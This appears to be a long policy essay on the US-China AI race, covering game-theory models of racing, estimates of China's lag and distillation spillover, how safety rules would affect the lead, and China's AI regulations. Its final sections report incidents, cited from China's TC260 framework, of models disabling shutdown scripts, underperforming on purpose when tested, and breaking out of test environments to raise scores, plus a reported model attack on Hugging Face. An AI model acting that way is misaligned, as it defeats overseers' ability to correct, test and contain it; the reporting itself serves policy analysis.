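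Ordinary impatience would not push d as low as 0.9 a month, but the chance that the race will end might. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone builds an AI that settles the contest, d can be no higher than 0.9, because there may be no next month in which to punish a cheat. With a 20% chance, the United States would have to notice cheating within four months instead of ten. The size of the prize matters as much. If racing alone were worth 20 a month instead of 5, with d still at 0.9, the United States would have to notice within one month. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, Aschenbrenner rejected a safety treaty for much the same reason. He thought that breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a state that had agreed to hold back, would be too easy and too tempting close to superintelligence.

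Abraham and colleagues include this ending in a second version of their model, in which AGI may arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, if careful development brings good returns in the meantime, and if the cautious country keeps a fair chance of winning. If the single game was a prisoner's dilemma and both countries knew in advance which round would be the last, both would race in that round, since no punishment could follow. They would therefore race in the round before it too, and so on back to the first. Even where restraint can last, it is not guaranteed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), mutual racing remains a stable outcome after an agreement becomes possible.

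### How much caution a racer gives up

In the games so far, each country has had only two choices. A racer can also trade a little safety for a little speed, and two formal models predict how much safety it will give up.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

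If all teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 and full enmity (e = 1), its precautions leave a 50% chance of disaster. This formula captures Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's argument that a country well ahead has room to be careful. But halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that widens the lead may gain nothing if it also makes the rival more hostile.

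In the model, surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A team that sees a rival just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing cannot tell whether taking a risk would help. When all capabilities are known, halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it from 42% to 67%. But if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

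The rule that the highest score always wins is unrealistic, since research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Knowing the rival's capability raises the risk only if the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races it lowers the risk, partly because states often learn that they are too far apart for a close race.

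American and Chinese companies publish many of their models' test results, so each side has some idea of the other's position. That openness may make both sides less careful if recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into victory, but it should make them more careful if AI progress depends more on luck or if leads don't last. Whether a lead of a few months is decisive therefore affects how dangerous the race is, as well as who would win it.

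Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because a cautious state bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while both states share the benefit. If the states are complete enemies, know nothing about capabilities and influence the danger equally, precautions can fall by half.

But a laggard doesn't always gamble. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology before it has caught up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. By that model, China would have reason to wait if it were behind and only moderately hostile.

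### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race to superintelligence using the premises of its supporters. They argue that racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and if governments are rational and understand this. Given those premises, they see three dangers in racing.

The first risk is war, because if China understood that an American superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought that it could win. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because China keeps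 pace if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they cannot.

The second danger is loss of control. AI would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for anyone to catch up, and that speed would also leave little time to learn how to control it. The third is that the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, making a coup easier. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a successful American project could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

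They conclude that the race is an assurance game and illustrate it with payoffs that differ more than those in the earlier example. In the order their text describes, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival holds back is above 1/9, compared with 2/3 before. If mutual restraint is that valuable, neither state needs to be nearly certain that the other will hold back.

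The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner's plan because he accepts both premises. It is weaker against people who want a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence. A government that wants such a lead may not expect to gain a decisive advantage or to provoke an attack.

The argument also does not show that a government will trust its rival. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards being at China's mercy as at least as bad as losing control, so it builds one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible. Like Rendall and colleagues, they also stress that American racing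 could lead China to race.

### States, companies and guesses

These games treat the United States and China as two players with clear goals, but no single person decides for either country. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government also plays a game to stay in power, with a presidential election every four years, and may prefer short-term gains for itself to what is best for the country over decades. A president might reject a slowdown if its benefits would only arrive under the next president. A payoff table for the United States as a whole leaves out this electoral motive.

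Companies compete as well. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, but describe the real contest as several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. Armstrong and colleagues' result for larger numbers of teams suggests that a federal law could lower the danger by making American companies act more like a single team, even if China's behaviour did not change. A company might also keep racing after its government had decided to hold back, and the other state could then see a breach that the government had not ordered.

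The payoffs are guesses. Nobody has measured what Xi Jinping would give to lead in AI or how much he fears losing control of it, and changing one such guess moves the threshold in the LessWrong post from 50% to 1%. Most of the models also assume that both countries have the same beliefs. If the United States thinks racing alone is worth 3, because it fears disaster, while China thinks it is worth 5, then China races whatever the United States does, and the United States does better by racing too. American fear of AI is therefore not enough to produce mutual restraint in a single round. Beijing would have to share the fear, or expect the United States to notice cheating soon enough to punish it.

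## Would China overtake if American law slowed American labs?

China would gain from racing only if it could get ahead. An American law would let it do so only if the law slowed American labs for longer than Chinese labs need to catch up. Estimates of how long catching up would take start from the current gap between the two countries' labs.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Researchers measure the gap by finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that laboratories release models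 weeks or months apart, so the gap moves in jumps. It looks shortest just after a big Chinese release.

Newer figures mostly fall inside Epoch's range. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In August, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, used a gap of about eight months in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). In November, Epoch compared the Chinese model GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and found a gap of six or seven months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

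Whether China would overtake also depends on the task. Within hours of its launch, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top the Arena's coding leaderboard. But CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a joint American and British government assessment that put the same model about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the American margin in the Arena's user ranking at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. On the harder mix of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis uses, Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

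Comparing release dates probably makes the lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would bring Epoch's average lead to about nine months. The two-month figure is one writer's judgement, but it is hard to dispute that some time should be added.

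Catch-up time is how long a follower would need to reach today's best model if the leader stopped. The figures above would match it only if the follower, working alone, advanced as fast as the leader did. Chinese laboratories have had stronger American models to learn from, so alone they might need longer than seven months. They might also need less, if they now have more compute than American laboratories had at the same stage. Nobody can observe catch-up time while the leader keeps moving, so it has to be forecast, and the largest unknown in that forecast is spillover.

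### How much Chinese progress comes from American work?

ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind another and meets less wind. Besides distillation and published research, the help includes gossip, theft, and the knowledge that an idea works, which saves the follower from paying for experiments that fail. The best-known estimate, from IFP, covers distillation alone. It has three steps:

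1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so the second step implies that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months of lead. Distillation then helps Chinese companies as much as two doublings of their compute would, which is a fourfold increase.

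There is little direct evidence for the third step. IFP relied partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the answers of its strong model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same experiments. On a test of difficult science questions, the trained models did as well as ordinary models that had used several times more compute. On a mathematics test, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times more. The result therefore seems to depend heavily on the test. Epoch guesses that, for broad ability, the method reduces the compute needed by several times. A factor of four fits that guess, but so would three or six.

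The 13-month estimate depends on the compute ratio and on how many months a doubling is worth, and estimates of both differ. Parrack puts the ratio between the two countries at nine, which would give about ten months at IFP's rate. Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the ratio at ten but values a tenfold advantage at one to two years. By his estimate, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. Chinese laboratories are only about seven months behind, so if he is right, they get even more from American work than IFP thinks.

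Saif Khan, an American policy analyst, gives an estimate close to IFP's. He says in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan also co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate may not be independent.

ChinaTalk suspects that all spillover together is worth more than 6.5 months. Frontier laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for practice environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. Some months later, suppliers often sell the same products more widely and far more cheaply, so laboratories that wait can get the same training for less money. The newsletter AI Proem's *Part I: The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* similarly attributes the months-long lag to delayed access to such material, not to worse Chinese researchers.

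There are also reasons to think spillover matters less. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert judges that the distillation campaigns Anthropic has disclosed had very mixed effects, and says most distillation is a routine way of cleaning up data. Chinese labs may also find ways to get more out of each chip, since a company short of chips has more reason to try risky ideas for saving them. DeepSeek invented methods that save compute, and Epoch estimates that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, a comparable model, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

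Epoch doubts that ingenuity explains why the gap stays small. Testing ideas takes compute, and AI companies use more of it on experiments than on final training runs, so a laboratory with ten times as much can test more ideas. Most of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from laboratories with plenty of compute, and Chinese inventions also spread to the United States. Epoch concludes that ingenuity probably can't fully make up for having a tenth of the compute, but acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a big breakthrough could change this.

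A laboratory copying a new American model would need perhaps three months to train its own version, even if it understood the model on the day of its release, and the American laboratory would keep advancing during that time.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

Alexander thinks that attention to AI safety has an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". His conversion of compute into time allows a rough check. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, a laboratory that used 1% of its compute to comply with safety rules would lose two or three days. One that used 10% would lose two to five weeks.

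This calculation leaves out staff time, and a company that postponed a release for fear of a fine would lose more. Still, American state laws would have to be far more burdensome than they look to use up a six-month lead. Alexander's argument doesn't apply to pacing rules, which are meant to cause delay.

### Holding finished models back

ChinaTalk's December article works through two slower scenarios. In one, American laboratories keep building but hold each model longer for testing before release. Suppose that learning from released American models gives China six months of progress and that the law delays each release by six months. Chinese laboratories would then get those models six months later than they do now, so they would lose about as much as the delay seems to give them. ChinaTalk concludes that the true gap would probably hold and might widen.

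The argument is strongest for software. American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning, but a customer who uses a model to write code still sees the files it edits and the tests it runs, and Chinese laboratories can train on those. ChinaTalk thinks these laboratories have gained most from American models in coding, and are closest to the frontier there. A model used only inside the company that built it does not provide them with this training data.

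But other kinds of spillover can happen without a release. Spies can steal an unreleased model, employees talk, and suppliers will still sell last year's training data. If most spillover happens in these ways, a delay would protect less than ChinaTalk's example suggests.

A long delay would also eventually stop protecting the public. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. If Washington held back every such model for a year, a Chinese equivalent could reach the public first, possibly as an open-weight model without safeguards. American companies would still have stronger models in their own data centres, but ordinary defenders would not have access to them. A testing period shorter than the American lead would avoid this problem.

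### Limiting compute or automated research

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, which is closer to pacing, the law restricts either the compute used in development or the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a large part of its lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took.

By IFP's figures, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose one doubling, worth a little over three months, and would still have eight times as much compute as Chinese laboratories. Without spillover, that remaining advantage would be worth nearly ten months. If Chinese laboratories continued to recover half of the advantage through distillation, the American lead would settle at about five months. If they continued to recover 6.5 months regardless of its size, the lead would settle at about three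 months.

That loss happens only once, as long as the half still in use keeps growing as fast as China's stock. A fixed ceiling would set American laboratories back much further. If they had to stay at their present compute while Chinese laboratories doubled theirs every year, China would catch up in four years. The wording of a limit could therefore matter more than how strict it is on the first day.

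The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate. In April 2026 Epoch described the gains from using AI to speed up research as perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. If Amodei is right that progress has already accelerated drastically, American labs would lose their fastest-growing advantage under a ban on automated research. The danger of China overtaking would be greatest if Chinese labs kept automating their own research with models nearly as good as the American ones.

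### Stopping altogether

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what happens if the leader halts. The follower moves forward by its own research and by spillover:

follower's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is the distance the follower's own research covers each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that spillover closes each month. Spillover slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to learn.

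Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead and the follower moves 16.7 units a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. Spillover accounts for 13.3 of those units and the follower's own research for 3.4. If the leader stops, the follower covers only 69 units in the first six months, because spillover shrinks along with the gap. By then it is moving at less than half its original speed and needs another six months to cover the last 31 units, so closing a six-month lead takes twelve months.

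In general, when a is constant, catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of spillover to own research at the moment when the leader stops. Gan's full calibration also lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. In that version a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from spillover and again needs 12 months. Followers that rely less on spillover catch up sooner, even when they also start six months behind:

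| Share of progress from spillover | Own research speed, compared with the leader's at the same capability | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None, with as much compute as the leader | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The last figure is below six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower would have more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

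Gan took the 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lead from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much spillover would make both figures true. The 81% is therefore the spillover share that a 12-month catch-up time implies, and it is sensitive to the length of the lead. In the simpler version with constant research speed, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. He describes the result as a scenario, not an estimate of what either country can do.

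Other evidence gives similar figures, though with wide margins. On IFP's numbers, Chinese laboratories would be 13 months behind without any spillover, so they would need about 13 months to reach today's frontier alone and less with some help. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls 16-fold a year by one method and 60-fold by another. At those rates, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model after 8 to 12 months. Part of the fall in compute needed comes from American research, so it would slow during a halt, but China would also be adding chips.

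A leader that slows down without stopping can do much better. In Gan's model, it stays ahead indefinitely if its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed in the calibration. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, this takes less than 2% of the compute the leader normally spends on research. The calculation assumes that China's own research is as slow as an 81% spillover share implies. A leader moving that slowly would also lose nearly all of its lead, and would have little time to respond if China sped up.

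In the model, halving the rate of spillover lengthens the catch-up time by almost three months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by a little over one. The comparison is rough, and Gan doesn't consider what either change would cost or whether it is feasible.

### When a rule at home raises risk worldwide

A unilateral rule can go wrong even if the United States stays ahead. Gan tracks the risk of catastrophe from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each month that a powerful model is in use adds risk, and so does training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both risks. At full speed, three quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months, when models are strongest.

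The table shows the chance of catastrophe worldwide if the leader adopts a rule and the follower keeps racing. The parts don't always add up to the total because of rounding.

| Leader's rule | Worldwide | Caused by the leader's AI | Caused by the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Spend 25% of compute on safety instead of 5%, at customers' expense | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Pause for 12 months at the start and do safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
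| Spend 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Never exceed a monthly limit on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Do research only with models some months old | 87% | 51% | 36% |

If the leading country had no rival, the last two rules would make it safer. The monthly limit would lower its risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would lower it to 68%. With a rival, both rules make the world less safe than an open race, because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when each month is most dangerous. The follower, which has no such rule and learns about safety half as fast, then has time to draw close, so two very powerful programmes, one of them careless, run side by side for longer.

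An early pause gives the leader extra months while models are still weak, and what it learns in that time makes every later model safer. Spending more on safety at customers' expense does not slow the leader, and it cuts worldwide risk from 80% to 57%. Neither result supports the claim that every safety rule helps China.

The percentages depend heavily on further assumptions. The 75% risk at full speed comes from the same worked example as the 12 months, and Gan chose to have the follower learn about safety at half speed. The most important assumption is that all danger ends when the first country reaches the top level, for instance because the winner can then protect everyone. If the follower also continues to the top level, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in an open race and still 94% after the leader's 12-month pause. With the pause, it falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety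 as fast as the leader, which is a reason to share safety research even with a rival that refuses to slow down.

### How China could overtake

To overtake, China's own research would have to advance faster than that of the slowed American labs, since a follower gets no spillover from a rival it has passed. The best argument that this could happen starts with signs that Chinese labs do more than copy. White House officials wrote in April 2026 that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese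 SI models* (2026), but the White House has said that Moonshot used data illicitly obtained from American labs.

China also has the researchers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* argues that Chinese progress depends on American help, but it also notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China and that more of them now stay there to work. Epoch points out that a lab that has caught up by copying is better placed to pull ahead with its own invention. During an American halt, China might therefore catch up through spillover, and its own researchers might then take it further.

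The case that China would overtake is weakest on compute. ChinaTalk's older article *Chinese AI Will Match America's* explains that export controls hurt a whole industry more than any single training run, so a country short of chips can still gather enough for a few large runs. Beijing could try to pool its chips in one project, but AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that China pools nearly all its compute by 2027 while the United States pools hardly any, and still expects an American advantage. According to IFP figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, more than two-fifths of China's AI compute comes from rented foreign data centres or smuggled chips. Washington has begun to close off both. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether Chinese chips can support long training runs at close to Western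 performance. Alexander says the Chinese themselves expect to need ten years to catch up in chip production.

Timing could matter more than any of this. In Gan's calibration, research becomes ten times as productive over the period he models. A strict American freeze would therefore be most dangerous if it came after Chinese laboratories had also learned to automate research and lasted well beyond a year. The danger would increase if American companies kept selling their best models during the freeze, because Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them until they caught up.

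Even if China overtook the United States, it might not keep the lead. Gan considers a leader that waits 36 months while the follower advances. The follower overtakes, but then has only its own slow research to rely on. The leader restarts with three years of extra compute and still reaches the top level first, in month 40. This recovery depends on the low estimate of China's own research and on China doing nothing decisive while it is ahead.

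American companies' recent defences against distillation may show whether the low estimate is right. If Chinese laboratories depend on spillover as heavily as IFP and Gan suppose, the gap should widen during 2027, and Tom's Hardware reports that it could reach nine months. If the gap stayed near six months, that would mean China's own research is faster than IFP and Gan think, and that an American slowdown would be riskier. Washington tightened its chip rules at nearly the same time, so it will be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

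## Does China regulate its own AI, and has that slowed it?

China has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and burdensome in the world, though opponents of American AI laws often describe China as letting its laboratories do as they like. Chinese companies drew closer to their American rivals while working under these rules. Whether this means the United States could adopt similar or stricter rules without losing ground depends on what the Chinese rules cover.

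### The binding rules

Chinese regulators first wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts, videos or products each user sees. They then regulated synthetic media such as deepfakes, which are fake recordings of real people. After ChatGPT appeared, they wrote rules for generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the dates of these first three sets of rules.

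| Rules on | In force since | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Software that selects what users see |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Images, sound, video and text that AI makes or alters |
| Generative AI | 15 August 2023 | Chatbots and other generators open to the public |
| Labelling | 1 September 2025 | Marks that identify AI-generated content |
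| Humanlike chatbots | 15 July 2026 | Services that imitate a person's company or emotions |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the chief internet regulator, led the work on all five. Government departments issued them, so they rank below laws passed by the legislature, but companies must obey them. The legislature has also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in a revision that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, the revision supports basic AI research and calls for better ethics rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger oversight. These aims are broad, and companies' detailed duties are in the departments' rules.

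Five departments jointly issued the newest rules, Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports. A company must assess the safety of a humanlike chatbot and send the result to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Users must have an easy way to leave the conversation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

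### What a company does before release

According to Sheehan, the 2023 measures on generative AI have had by far the most effect. A developer has to register its model with the government, screen the training data and test the model with thousands of questions about sensitive political and social subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers have to be "correct". The training data and any existing model the company builds on must come from lawful sources.

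The test shows whether a model follows Chinese censorship rules and certain social norms. It is poor evidence about dangerous abilities, since a model that gives approved answers about Taiwan could also be very good at breaking into computers.

Regulators left much of the detail to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write. Chinese officials call their approach "small, fast, flexible". They issue a narrow regulation quickly, see how it works and reuse its tools in the next one.

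### Delays and penalties

The rules delayed companies at first. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Chinese companies postponed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the measures, then released several major products once the measures took effect. Sheehan adds that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve their models. Others looked at the requirements, gave up generative AI and moved into industrial uses of AI.

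Approval has become easier since then. CAC officials had only a crude understanding of the technology when they first met companies about their algorithms in 2022. They have since spent years designing tests and reviewing the results with developers, and Sheehan finds their enforcement far more streamlined and reasonable. He gives no current figure for the delay, so it is unclear how much remains.

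Chinese authorities also punish misuse. People's Daily Online reports that the CAC penalised accounts that used AI to mimic public figures in misleading advertising. Police in Jiangsu province detained an internet user accused of using AI to spread a false story about the punishment of two officials. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, over an app that produced obscene content. Both appealed. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter| Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* describes a company that supplied datasets for AI training and handled facial data without first assessing the privacy risks. Police penalised the company and ordered it to correct the fault.

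These cases concern deception, obscenity and privacy. In none of them did the authorities punish a leading laboratory for building a dangerous model.

The fines are small for large companies. A 2025 draft of the revised Cybersecurity Law proposed a maximum of 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, which is close to the $1 million per violation that California can seek. The CAC can apply more pressure by keeping a chatbot off the Chinese market. China also requires faster reporting. Since November 2025, network operators have had one to four hours to report cybersecurity incidents above a certain severity, whereas New York will give developers 72 hours and California gives them 15 days. However, the Chinese deadline applies to breaches of computer security, which might not include a model behaving dangerously in a laboratory.

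### Where the rules stop

Article 2 limits the 2023 measures to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. It explicitly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures therefore affect training only through the data used for a future public product, and do not restrict how much compute a laboratory uses, what abilities it aims for, or how it uses a model internally.

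Under the 2023 measures, a Chinese company could train a model much stronger than anything on sale and use it for a year to speed up its own research without having to tell the CAC. California is stricter here because its reporting duties extend to internal use.

Military use is outside the measures for the same reason, since an army that uses AI in its own operations is not offering a public service. Kyle Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both attack and defence. The rules therefore do not cover the uses that most alarm American officials.

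Two measures from 2026 may reach further. In March several departments ordered organisations whose AI work could raise ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Some high-risk work that affects behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. Latham & Watkins' description does not limit this duty to products for the public. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions. It also states that users should keep the final say over decisions.

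Most of China's binding rules, then, apply at the point of release, so they can delay a product without slowing the research behind it.

### What exists on extreme risks

The main Chinese text on extreme risks is a framework that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote under the CAC's guidance. The committee published the first version in September 2024, the second a year later, and the third on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

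TC260's AI safety framework has addressed loss of control since its first version. According to CNA, TC260 wrote in that version that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In the second, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle. The third, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), describes incidents in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, did worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will escape human control.

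Alongside these warnings, TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" and counts foreign export controls as a security risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. On catastrophic risks, its principles call for active study of norms that could win broad agreement, an early stage of rulemaking. Its advice on agents is more concrete. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, each agent should have an identity and only the access its task needs, humans should approve high-risk actions, and an agent's credentials should be withdrawn when it is retired. TC260 sorts risks into five levels and leaves each industry to work out its own details.

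Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explained on state television that the framework is non-binding guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). A company that ignores it may therefore have trouble with regulators later. In a second report, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), one specialist describes a system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. An official from a CAC technical centre acknowledges in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for polluted training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards.

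Voluntary frameworks can lead to binding rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the framework's second version was not a binding regulation but might preview technical standards, and possibly regulations. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who heads the safety research group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Developers have no new obligations under the standard until officials finish it.

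Seventeen Chinese firms have endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a more demanding framework written by Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, under which developers test a model for extreme risks before release. No regulator enforces the commitments or the framework.

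China plans a comprehensive AI law but has not passed one. The State Council, China's cabinet, promised in its 2026 legislative programme to accelerate the law, but none of the 14 draft laws it planned to submit to the legislature was about AI, according to National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November an official of the planning agency again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the promise and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Scholars at Zhejiang University published a proposed text in October, but it has no legal force. The eventual law could add duties on dangerous capabilities, or it could mainly promote the industry. The official phrase, "healthy development" of AI, is consistent with either.

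### Which risks worry Beijing

The rules focus on content because of what Chinese leaders fear. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that they worry more about political and social harm than about a threat to humanity's existence. They do not want deepfakes of political leaders, or chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square killings. They also worry about users becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, children's safety, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party.

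An article by the state security minister, Chen Yixin, supports this ranking. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises the six dangers he named in September 2026. He put political security first, because hostile forces could use AI to mass-produce rumours and propaganda. The others, in order, were cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, foreign monopolies on technology, pressure on the way China governs society, and changes in warfare. He did not list loss of control over AI.

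Chan thinks two large-scale dangers are nevertheless gaining attention. The first is cyberattacks. Officials warned about the agent OpenClaw, which many Chinese users had downloaded, and the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the security services. The second is runaway AI. State media widely covered the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That month Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control", and a senior CAC official later warned of "extreme loss of control".

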